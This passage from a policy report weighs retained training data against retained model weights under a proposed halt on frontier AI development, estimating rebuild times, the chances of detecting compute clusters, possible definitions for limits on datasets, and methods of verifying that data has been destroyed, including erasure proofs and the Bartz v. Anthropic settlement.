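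| Cached web for browsing practice | Common Crawl, without working pages | Months | Yes |
| User conversations | WildChat | Months with a popular chatbot, years without | Yes, if chatbots close |
| Licensed archives | Very little | Weeks to months if the owner cooperates | Slightly |
| Scanned books | Pirate libraries | Six months for two million | Slightly |
| Preference data | Labels from AI judges | Weeks | No |
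| Outputs of the strongest models | Outputs of public models | Days if the weights survive, otherwise not until a rebuild | No, once the weights are gone |
| Environments for professional work | A few open collections | Many months, perhaps years | Yes, as experts and suppliers move on |

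## Retained data compared with retained weights

AI security policy usually puts weights first. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND called them the crown jewels of an AI company. Weights are the product of everything the company spent on data, algorithms and computing, and a thief could use them almost without restriction. Other people think data matters just as much. If they are right, a state that destroyed its weights but kept its data would have given up very little. The Atlantic Council (2025), a think tank in Washington, warned that policy tends to focus on one component at a time, such as training data around 2017 and weights now. It thought this led people to treat open questions about what drives progress as settled.

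The claim that retained data matters as much as retained weights rests on four premises:

1. A model's abilities come mainly from its training data.
2. A party with the data can get everything else it needs to train the model.
3. The party could not soon find or make other data as good.
4. Rebuilding the model from the data would be too quick or too well hidden for other states to stop.

### How far the dataset determines the model

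*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a blog post by OpenAI employee jbetker, makes a strong form of the argument that abilities come from data. After almost a year of training generative models at the company, jbetker had noticed that any model with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same dataset, gave nearly the same results. Image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. On this view, a name such as ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset, and the network's design affects only how efficiently training uses computing power to reproduce that dataset.

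The post reports no measurements, but the crossed experiment of 2026 gives it some support, since a better corpus helped old and new recipes about equally. In a related argument, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) criticised regulators for neglecting data and pointed out that fairly small models can match much larger ones after training on sufficiently specific datasets.

However, jbetker's claim is about the abilities a model ends up with, and a party racing to rebuild a model cares about how long training takes. Two designs could converge on the same abilities even if one needed a hundred times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that such differences grow with scale. The claim also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model learns from its own attempts, and producing enough of them takes a lot of compute as well as good tasks.

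A trained model probably approximates its dataset closely enough for the argument, but that does not make retained data more useful than retained weights. If the approximation is close, the weights already contain most of what could be learned from the dataset, and the developer has already paid for the computing used to train the model.

### What else a rebuild needs

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare stolen weights with stolen algorithmic insights. They count methods of cleaning and curating data as insights, but not raw datasets or weights, so the term covers a data pipeline but not the corpus it produces. Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". An insight provides no model, but it can improve every model its holder later trains, so they consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

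They add that a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The same is true of a corpus. A state that had a frontier developer before the halt would probably still have the training code and many of the staff, although engineers' know-how fades over a long halt. Its chips might be in monitored buildings. A state that had only stolen a corpus would have to find much more, so the second premise holds for few states other than the former leaders.

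For those former leaders, records of past experiments could save more money than the corpus. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable because the hardware served many projects. Still, a party that kept its pipeline and notes could skip the earlier research and trial runs.

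### A simple model of rebuilding time

There seems to be no published formula for how long a rebuild would take. The following one is an original simplification, intended for comparing cases and not for forecasting:

rebuilding time = max(time to get chips, time to get data, time to get working code) + C / (m × R)

The party can prepare its chips, data and code at the same time, so preparation takes only as long as the slowest of the three. C is the number of operations that training would take with a reference dataset. The compute multiplier m measures how much better or worse the party's own data is than the reference dataset, and R is the effective speed of its chips.

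Suppose the party wants to rebuild a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about the figure that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them would need

5 × 10^24 / (1,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) = 1.26 × 10^7 seconds = 146 days.

On sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, the same run would take 25 years.

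If the party's data were twelve times worse, the gap between the oldest and newest corpora in the crossed experiment, m would be 1/12 and the 146 days would become 4.8 years. This may overstate how much data matters, because the party would download today's best public corpus rather than one from 2019. No frontier company has published how far its private data is ahead of that public corpus.

The published comparisons come from smaller companies. Reflection's private classifier gave a multiplier of 1.35 over the better public one. *BeyondWeb* describes a larger gap for a private corpus made by DatologyAI. A model with 8 billion weights needed 66.2 billion tokens of this corpus to match its performance after 180 billion tokens of Nemotron-Synth, the strongest synthetic corpus in the comparison. That is a factor of 2.7, and the factor was 7.7 against RedPajama, an older public corpus. DatologyAI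 sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting a large factor. These runs also used less than a five-hundredth of the computing in the example above.

The table shows how long training would take with each gap, leaving out preparation.

| Party's data | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the original | 146 days | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 1.35 times worse | 197 days | 20 days | 2 days |
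| 2.7 times worse | 395 days | 39 days | 4 days |
| 12 times worse | 4.8 years | 175 days | 18 days |

Good data saves the most time when chips are scarce. Data 2.7 times worse would delay a party with 1,000 chips by more than eight months, but one with 100,000 chips by less than three days. The strongest models of 2026 probably took much more computing than gpt-oss-120B. For a model that took a hundred times as much, 100,000 chips would need as long as 1,000 chips do in the table, so data quality would again matter a great deal.

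Among other simplifications, the formula treats all the data as necessary from the start, although a party needs training environments only after pretraining. Suppose the chips take four months to prepare, the pretraining run takes five, and the environments take twelve. The formula gives 17 months, but a party that started building its environments immediately, and pretrained in the meantime, could begin post-training after twelve.

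It also holds R fixed. If computing capacity doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a party that started with 1,000 chips would have the equivalent of 16,000 after two years, and the 146-day run would take nine days. The time needed to remake lost data would then matter much more than the data's efficiency.

Finally, the multiplier may change with scale, and the run in the example is 500,000 times larger than any in the crossed experiment. That alone could make the 4.8-year figure far too high.

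### How replaceable a private corpus is

Even a very large private corpus may be quick to remake. DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, another trillion were multilingual text, and 800 billion were code. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues achieved with a small rewriting model, 1,000 H100s could generate 8 trillion tokens in ten days.

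The party would also have to know which pages to rewrite and in what style, which DatologyAI learned through experiments. But those choices are part of the pipeline, and a capable team could probably repeat the experiments in weeks or months. The third premise is therefore weak for most pretraining text. It is much stronger for environments built by professionals, which could take years to replace, and for outputs of models that no longer exist.

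### Running weights and hiding a training run

Running a model from retained weights takes far fewer chips than rebuilding it from retained data. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up about half of that at one byte each, so an unregistered cluster of this size could run the model. At a tenth of their peak speed, the chips would produce about 21,000 tokens a second in total across all users. The same cluster would need 15 years to repeat the pretraining run that R1 was built on.

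The holder can also improve the model. Training takes several times as much memory as running the model, so sixteen chips could not retrain all of R1. The holder could instead use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would take 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP of training, the amount at which the draft treaty begins to require approval.

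Scher and colleagues recognise that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take more invasive inspections. This is partly why they want to halt development before such models exist. A small cluster still limits what a party can do. A state that wanted to use a retained model across its army or economy would need many more chips, and other governments would be more likely to notice them.

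A party with only data has to carry out a large training run, which inspectors might detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as clusters shrink. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that identified data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

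The 1,000-chip run in the example could therefore take place in a building that looks ordinary from above. To finish in the same 146 days, a party with data 2.7 times worse would need 2,700 chips, and one with data twelve times worse would need 12,000, enough for satellites to find reliably. Retained data can thus help even a party in no hurry, by keeping its run below the size at which detection becomes likely.

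The evidence on detection is limited, because the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that actively hides its facilities could conceal larger ones. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the others are traceable but that about a million may remain unaccounted for.

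A party could also spread the training over many small sites, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, has since added a limit on memory to the rules for unregistered clusters, which should nearly double the cost of such a scheme. It also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. That estimate is for a frontier-scale run. The run in the example needs 1,000 H100s, or 63 clusters of sixteen before allowing for the internet links between them, which would slow the training. The real number would therefore be higher, but a government could probably keep a hundred sites secret more easily than tens of thousands.

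So whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size of the model. A rebuild of gpt-oss-120B would take months but might well go unnoticed. A run a hundred times larger would occupy 100,000 H100s for 146 days. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a facility of that size difficult to conceal, though they do not rule out concealing one.

### Four cases

The table compares four parties that each want a model like the one in the example and have 1,000 H100s ready. For public data, it uses the range of 1.35 to 2.7 times worse.

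| What the party kept | Time until it has the old capability | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | Hours | Improve the old model at once, or train a new one on the old data |
| Weights only | Hours | Improve the old model at once, but collect new data for a successor |
| Data only | 146 days, plus post-training | Train further models on the same data |
| Neither | 197–395 days, plus post-training and the time to remake its data | Start from public data and methods |

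Weights are clearly worth more than data for recovering the old model. A party with weights can recover it within hours, while a party with only data has to repeat the training and needs about five months even if everything goes well. A party with only weights can also use the model to write some of the training data it lost.

A party that lost the finished model but kept the pretrained version could rebuild it much faster than one with only the data. R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, or about six days on 1,000 chips. Repeating the pretraining run behind it would take another 88 days. An order to destroy a model would therefore have to cover the pretrained version as well as the finished one.

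The best reason to doubt this ranking is that the third party could download a public model, rather than start from random weights, and train it further on its private data, as DeepSeek did with R1's stored outputs. The draft treaty would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s three days. Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's lead a company's full private data could restore in this way. If it could restore most of the lead, keeping only the data would be nearly as useful as keeping the weights. That seems more likely for a narrow skill such as contest mathematics than for broad knowledge or long tasks with software tools.

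### When data matters more

Retained data becomes decisive when the weights are gone and chips are available again. Suppose two rivals destroy their models under supervision, but one secretly keeps its data. If the agreement collapses and each has 1,000 H100s ready, the one with data finishes pretraining between seven weeks and eight months sooner, based on the same range for public data. With 100,000 chips each, its lead in pretraining a model of this size shrinks to a few days. The one without data would still have to remake its post-training data, which could take much longer.

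Data also matters more when an agreement caps the size of training runs. Extra chips then let a party finish training sooner but not train a larger model, so what it can build depends on its methods and data. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a party could reach the level of the example model if its data and methods together were five times as efficient as the originals.

Other draft agreements set much higher caps. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four ban training above a fixed size: 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' proposal, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two. Only the 10^24 cap would forbid the run in the example. Under the others, a party that had destroyed the weights of such a model could rebuild it without exceeding the cap, though one of the proposals would require a licence for a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Destroying the weights would achieve little unless the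 agreement also banned the rebuild or removed the data.

Retained data is also more useful than retained weights to a party that wants to go beyond the old frontier, because the corpus, pipeline and environments can be used to train the next model, while the old weights provide only the old capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone who had learned how to train models on human preferences before researchers published the method. That person would have had no model to run, but every model they trained afterwards would have been better.

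Extra chips speed up a known training run more than they speed up the research needed to replace this kind of knowledge. Four times as many chips would finish a known run in about a quarter of the time, but in Gan's model of research on new capabilities, four times as much computing only doubles the speed of progress.

Weights also help with new research, because AI models now do some of the work. Gan assumes that research goes ten times as fast with an AI better than human scientists in every field as with one that only automates machine-learning engineering. If the old model were that strong, its weights would probably be more useful than the data even to a party trying to build a more capable model, since the old model could redo much of the data work. The data would probably be the better starting point if the old model were of limited use for research.

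## Whether a limit on datasets can be defined

An agreement to destroy model weights would leave a large gap if it ignored the data, so negotiators might want to limit datasets too. They would first have to define which datasets the limit covers. The draft treaty defines chip clusters precisely but has no comparable definition for data. *Article II* counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second or are networked to work together, so an owner cannot escape the limit by dividing a cluster on paper.

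A definition could go by a dataset's size, its content, who or what wrote it, how much it has been processed, or what its owner keeps it for. Each of these criteria can be tested against ordinary collections, such as a national library's scanned books, a search engine's index of the web, Common Crawl's web archive, or a hospital's millions of patient records. None of these exists mainly to build frontier AI, and almost every government would reject a rule that banned them. The opposite case is a safety test in which a model carries out tasks in a simulated office while software grades it. The test is small and useful to inspectors, but a developer could train a model on it.

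### The draft treaty's wording

*Article II* lists "data curation" and "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, alongside network designs and training algorithms. *Article VIII* restricts research that improves those methods in ways that would make models more capable or efficient. A division of the treaty's new international agency would decide which of this research is banned and which may continue under monitoring.

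These articles restrict new work but not what developers already have. They would cover a developer that invented a better web filter during the halt, but not one that kept its 2026 filter. The wording also seems to permit using old methods on new material. A company could add to its data without improving its methods by running its 2026 pipeline on web pages from 2028, or by ordering another thousand training environments of the usual kind. The agency could close this gap, because *Article VIII* lets it change the definition of restricted research, but it would then need to define the data.

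Scher (2026) goes further than the treaty he helped to draft, arguing in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt has to cover data as well as computing and algorithms. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text in a training run, the models that may generate it or the subjects that the data covers, but concedes that improvements in data could be hard to define. All of these limits would apply to training, so a developer could still store any data it liked.

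### Size

Policymakers often describe advanced AI as the product of "large" datasets. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared seven influential papers, bills and laws. Four mentioned large amounts of data, but none specified an amount. It is also unclear what to count. The number of tokens in a text depends on the software that splits it, and the number of bytes depends on the file format. A hospital's 200,000 CT scans, at 300 megabytes each, would take up 60 terabytes, as much as a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

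A limit on text alone would avoid the problem with scans, but it would still cover the wrong datasets, because those that would be hardest to replace after a halt are mostly small. If the limit were a trillion tokens, a national library with 20 million scanned books of 100,000 tokens each would have twice that. DeepSeek-R1's archive of reasoning, with 4.3 billion tokens, would have less than half a percent of the limit, and a typical batch of preference data would have even less.

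A data limit low enough to hinder a rebuild would hinder training that the treaty allows too. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, which is about as much training as the draft would permit, took 5.5 trillion tokens. The limit would also be easy to evade, because files don't need to be near each other. Someone could spread a corpus over twenty disks in different cities and put it back together within days.

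Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider a dataset's size and content together, rather than size alone. They also assume that nobody will soon find a good way to shrink a dataset while keeping most of its effect on a model. If somebody did, a size limit would be even less effective.

### Content

Defining a limit by the content of the data works best for narrow and dangerous subjects. For example, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

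| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this level covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people |
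| BDL-4 | Enhanced traits, beyond those of known natural strains, in viruses likely to cause human pandemics |

Experiments give this approach some support. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without a wide class of viral genomes and did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and its predictions for other such viruses improved. A party that had kept the excluded data could therefore restore at least part of the capability the developers had tried to withhold.

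Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. The scheme depends on the assumptions that a model mainly gains abilities closely related to the content of its training data, and that measurements of what a virus does are more worrying than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences only, so the lower levels may need stricter treatment. The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public.

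The hospital would be largely unaffected because nearly all its records would be BDL-0. If it sequenced viruses from its patients, those files could fall under BDL-1 or higher. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when doctors need to share data quickly.

Even a narrow subject has unclear boundaries. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts biological topics into three sets so that developers can test which questions a model refuses, and the same sorting could help them exclude text from a training corpus. Its safest set includes harmless questions about risky topics, to mark where the boundary lies. An agreement that limited data by content would probably need a similar set of worked examples as well as a written rule.

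This method does not extend easily to general capability, because a model does not learn to reason from any single subject. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on introductory physics and chemistry textbooks, then combines them into instructions for a toy rocket that appear in neither. An inspector who checked each book separately would find nothing to object to.

Program code comes closest to being an exception. To prevent models that can automate AI research, Scher suggests that an agreement could, for example, limit code to 5% of a model's training tokens and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. In a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, the cap would still allow 275 billion tokens of code. A developer with more code could add other text until code's share fell to 5%, though training on the extra text would require more computing.

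The cap would also need a definition of code. A programming textbook is part prose and part code, and a spreadsheet contains formulas. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many of the tokens it learns from, and the rule would have to specify whether those count. These questions seem answerable, at least roughly, and the cap has the advantage of not affecting libraries and software archives. But it limits only what goes into a model, so a developer could keep all its code until the halt ended.

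Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe a further difficulty with broad categories such as harmful content. A developer might want to remove racist text, but a model may need to see some of it to recognise racism. They propose that safety agencies set the criteria for filtering, rather than relying on a universal definition. Developers above a certain size would disclose their datasets to a government auditor, under a reporting rule that only has to identify who must report.

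### Origin

A rule could treat text written by AI differently from text written by people, because synthetic data can carry the abilities of a destroyed model, whereas a novel or a news story cannot. But the term "AI-generated" covers far more than data that carries such abilities.

A literal ban on AI-generated data would cover the academic papers in Olmo 3's corpus, about 830 billion tokens, because a model transcribed them from page images. It would also cover text that a library extracts from its scans with similar software, and notes that a hospital's doctors dictate to an AI transcriber. A web archive contains large amounts of chatbot writing that its owner did not set out to collect. Many recent pages combine human and AI writing, because a person edited a chatbot's draft or a chatbot edited a person's.

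It is hard to tell synthetic text from human writing by the text alone. Detection software with the error rate that Graphite found on older articles would flag about 130 million of the web documents in Olmo 3's mixture as AI-generated, even if people had written every one. A rule based on the data's origin would therefore have to depend mostly on records of how a dataset was made. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that developers can generate synthetic data covertly, without a supplier who might keep such records.

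Scher's idea of restricting which models may generate data is more promising. Small models can rewrite web pages about as usefully as large ones, so an agreement could ban the stored outputs of the strongest models and still allow rewriting by small, approved ones, without hindering permitted developers much. "Text generated by R1" is a much clearer category than "synthetic text", and it covers the data a party would want for copying R1.

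### Processing

A limit could also distinguish raw data from curated data. Anyone could keep a raw crawl, but not the clean corpus that a pipeline makes from it. The rule would then target the stage where developers add most of the value.

But nearly every useful collection is curated in some way. Librarians choose their books, and hospitals sort their records by patient and diagnosis. A search engine removes spam and duplicates from its index and ranks the pages, much as a data pipeline does. Common Crawl's archive would count as raw under most definitions, but DCLM-Pool, which is text from that archive with very little filtering, could count as either raw or curated.

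The Olmo 3 pipeline shows how arbitrary a cut-off would be. A rule could set the cut-off at any step, from text extraction to the final mixing, but a developer could then store the data from one step earlier and finish the processing in days.

A developer could also keep the raw crawl and a list of the documents it had chosen from it. The list would contain no web text, so a ban on curated corpora would not cover it. An effective rule would have to cover selection lists, classifiers and filtering code. Those files have few uses outside search engines and AI training, so negotiators could describe them fairly clearly. The finished corpus is harder to distinguish from other collections, and good public corpora are available anyway.

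### Purpose

A ban on data "kept for training frontier AI" would exempt libraries and hospitals, regardless of the size or condition of their records. But it would depend on what the owner plans to do with the data, and the files look the same whatever those plans are. OpenAI uses its stored copy of the web to serve customers who search through ChatGPT, and it also trains models on cached pages. A government that wanted to keep a corpus could give it to a national archive and describe it as heritage.

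Safety tests are the hardest case. Mercor's professionals built their simulated companies as an evaluation suite, yet Dagher uses the suite as his main example of valuable training data, because models can practise in it as well as be tested. Scher wants third parties to test models during a halt, since an unexplained gain in ability could be a sign of forbidden work. Inspectors would need tests like Mercor's for this, so destroying every environment with an automatic grader would take away one of their tools.

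Controlling who holds the tests could settle this better than a definition. If inspectors held the only complete copies and ran them on their own machines, nobody would have to prove what the tests were for. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the most sensitive pathogen data, in which approved researchers would bring their code to a secure facility and take out only results that had passed a check. Such facilities already exist for health records, though not for very large training runs.

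### Export controls on training data

Governments have more experience restricting transfers of data than restricting possession of it. In 2024, President Biden signed an order that treats the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to China and some other countries as a national security threat. The Justice Department's rules under the order prohibit some sales and restrict others. They don't cover most trade in AI training data, because they exclude data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets.

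Dagher proposes a new order and an extended rule for "covered AI development services". The government would list the kinds of data covered, from expert-written reasoning to training environments, and the Chinese developers to whom American companies may not sell. For any other customer, the seller would have to find out who owns the company and what it plans to train. The rule would cover only data made to a customer's specifications, not open datasets. One reason is that American law protects free speech and exempts "informational materials" from the emergency powers the order would use, so a rule about a service is easier to defend than a rule about information.

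This approach avoids most of the difficulties above. Regulators would look at a contract between a known seller and a known buyer that describes what the data is for, so they would not have to decide whether a file is large, curated or written by AI. The rule would cover a custom version of Mercor's suite but not a library or web archive. But it would not cover data that a developer already had or made itself, which is most of the data that matters after a halt.

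In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that China's commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending AI training data abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

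In October, the ministry published a draft list that includes 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This entry restricts the models' technology and uses their training data to define which models the ban covers. The draft leaves out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It would also let foreign customers keep using Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public comment closed on November 15.

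The Chinese draft and Dagher's proposal both exempt what is already public and use official lists instead of a general definition. A dataset limit with the same two features might therefore be easier for the two governments to accept. It would still have to restrict what a country's own companies may keep, which neither set of controls does.

### Information in nuclear agreements

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted a kind of information inside a country's borders. An annex to it bars Iran from designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The same list also restricts physical equipment, such as certain detonation systems. It allows some of that equipment for approved non-nuclear purposes under monitoring, but makes no such exception for computer models.

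The clause barring Iran from simulating nuclear explosions is a useful precedent because it shows that states have accepted a limit on software in an arms agreement. But its negotiators had an easier task than they would with a text corpus, which has thousands of uses. Simulations of nuclear explosions have very few civilian uses, so the negotiators could define them by what they simulate and ban them completely. The clause covers designing, developing, acquiring and using these models, but not keeping them, so someone could argue that it allowed Iran to store an old model as long as nobody ran it. An agreement on training data would need to mention possession.

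Scher points to an older and broader precedent, the American law that makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. A state could treat its developers' pipeline code and research notes the same way. But the law's limits remain untested. In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. Also, secrecy would keep the notes from spreading, but it would not require their owner to give them up.

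### Data tied to named models

Neither size nor processing is enough on its own to define a limit on datasets, and purpose doesn't work when it depends on what an owner intends. Narrow content rules work for pathogen data but don't limit general capability. Scher's limits on code and on generating models could work for training runs. For stored data, the most workable definition probably refers to particular models.

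An agreement could list the frontier models whose weights it orders destroyed. It could then cover all non-public data that a developer used to train a listed model, commissioned for that purpose or generated with the model, together with the pipeline files. Whether data was covered would depend on past events rather than intentions, and a company's own records should show what happened. OpenAI already publishes a rough inventory of the data behind GPT-6 Astra, though it would need a far more detailed one.

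The table applies the main definitions to the test cases.

| Collection | Over a size limit | AI-generated | Curated | Kept for AI training | Non-public data tied to a listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned national library | Yes | If a model transcribed it | Yes | No | No |
| Search engine's index | Yes | In part | Yes | Disputed | Only if a listed model trained on it |
| Public web archive | Yes | In part | No | Disputed | No |
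| Hospital records | Perhaps | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Safety test | No | Often | Yes | Disputed | Only if a developer trained on it or ordered it for training |

Under the definition, a publisher that had licensed its archive to OpenAI could keep the original, and only OpenAI would have to give up its copy. The definition also covers the material that would be hardest to replace, namely professional training environments and the outputs of models that no longer exist, but it does not cover public text.

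A limit on datasets would still need some changes. Hundreds of millions of people have saved answers from ChatGPT, so the rule on model outputs would have to apply only to developers, their suppliers and anyone else with a bulk collection. A size threshold would help here, but it would miss some useful collections, since even a small archive of responses can improve a model's reasoning. The rule would have to cover rewritten copies, or a developer could have a small model rewrite its archive and claim to have a new dataset. It would also have to cover companies that sell training environments, because a supplier that sold one on a non-exclusive basis presumably still has it.

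The largest gap is that a list covers only models the negotiators know about. A secret government project could hold equally good data that no listed model had used. Before signing, a state could also put data outside the limit by having a company order environments for an unlisted model, or by publishing a private corpus so that it became exempt. Negotiators could address the second method by exempting only data that was public by a date well before the talks began, although the published corpus would still be available to everyone.

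## Checking that datasets have been destroyed

If negotiators agreed on a list of models and ordered developers to destroy the private data used to train them, inspectors would have to check whether any party still held that data (verification of possession). They could watch a developer wipe its disks, but they would also need to know that nobody had kept another copy.

Copying a file does not change the original, so inspectors cannot tell from the original how many copies exist. A server may log each time somebody reads a file, but the owner runs the server and can edit the log. A finished corpus fits on a few hard drives, which can be stored without power or staff. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall, but this method does not work for data because a developer can hand over every file and still keep copies.

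### What an erasure proof shows

Inspectors can at least establish that a particular device no longer holds the data. Perito and Tsudik (2010) described a way to do this for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device stores them all and computes a short code from the whole string, using the last bits as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device can't compute the code as the bits come in and discard the earlier ones. The inspector, who also has the string, computes the code independently and checks that the two match.

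The proof works because nobody can compress random bits. If someone secretly keeps b bits of old data on a device with room for M bits, they can store only M − b bits of the new string on it and have to guess the rest. The chance of guessing all b missing bits correctly is 2^−b. For 100 bits of old data, that is less than one in 10^30.

The method would be slow but practical for a large developer. A 20-terabyte hard drive that writes 250 megabytes a second takes 22 hours to fill and about as long to read back. A raw crawl of 25 petabytes would fill 1,250 of these drives, which inspectors could test in parallel. They would not need to see any of the developer's data, and the developer could keep its hardware.

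An inspector testing whether a device's memory has been erased has to know how much memory the device has and make sure that it cannot communicate with another machine during the test. Flash drives are a problem because they contain spare memory that the user cannot address. In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) took flash drives apart to see what remained after erasure. One drive's built-in erase command had reported success but left all the data intact. Shredding the drives avoids this problem.

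No proof of this kind can rule out a second copy on another device. In *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2020) point out that nobody can prove the deletion of ordinary encrypted data, because the holder could have copied it beforehand. Their method encodes data in quantum states that are physically impossible to copy. It would not help with files that have been stored on ordinary disks for years.

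### The pirated library in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A developer may not know how many copies of a dataset it has. A group of authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, and then at least five million files from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever" and kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Hundreds of engineers could open the library, no internal controls limited what they did with it, and some of them made further copies.

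Anthropic made still more copies during training. For each book it selected, it made a working copy, a cleaned copy and a version split into tokens, which it then copied repeatedly. The company said it would be impractical even to estimate the number of copies. It gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet of what had gone into various models' training data, but later withdrew it. The judge held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. Most of these details came out because the lawsuit let the authors demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

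The settlement relies much more on trust. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the files from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with every copy made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It must then send written certification to the authors' lawyers. The destruction clause does not provide for an outside audit of the company's storage. The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, so the certificate was due by August 19. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, keeps the court's power to enforce the terms, but the authors would first need some reason to suspect a breach.

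The clause also does not mention Books3, and it lets Anthropic keep the scans it made from printed books. The company had bought and scanned every book named in the lawsuit, so it can delete the pirated files and still have the text. It does not have to destroy anything that the law requires it to preserve. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Those suits may require Anthropic to keep some of the same files as evidence.

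Some authors wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete AI models too. The court refused, citing Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two libraries. According to the 2025 order, Anthropic had trained various models on parts of both. Both statements can be true if the company never released those models, but the settlement gives the authors no way to check this.

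Edward Lee, a law professor quoted in Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, warned that creators might find it harder to prove misuse if companies deleted datasets quickly. An arms agreement would face the same conflict between destroying data and keeping evidence. If inspectors let a developer wipe everything at the start of a halt, they would have little left to compare with a suspicious disk found later.

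### Certificates of deletion

American regulators have gone further than the Bartz court and ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them indefinitely. A settlement in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had built with improperly obtained user data.

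The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and said in a compliance report a year later that it had done so. Mintz takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. But Everalbum wrote the report, and it had allegedly broken an earlier promise to delete photos. Because a false report to the FTC can bring heavy penalties, the compliance report is more credible than an ordinary promise, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection.

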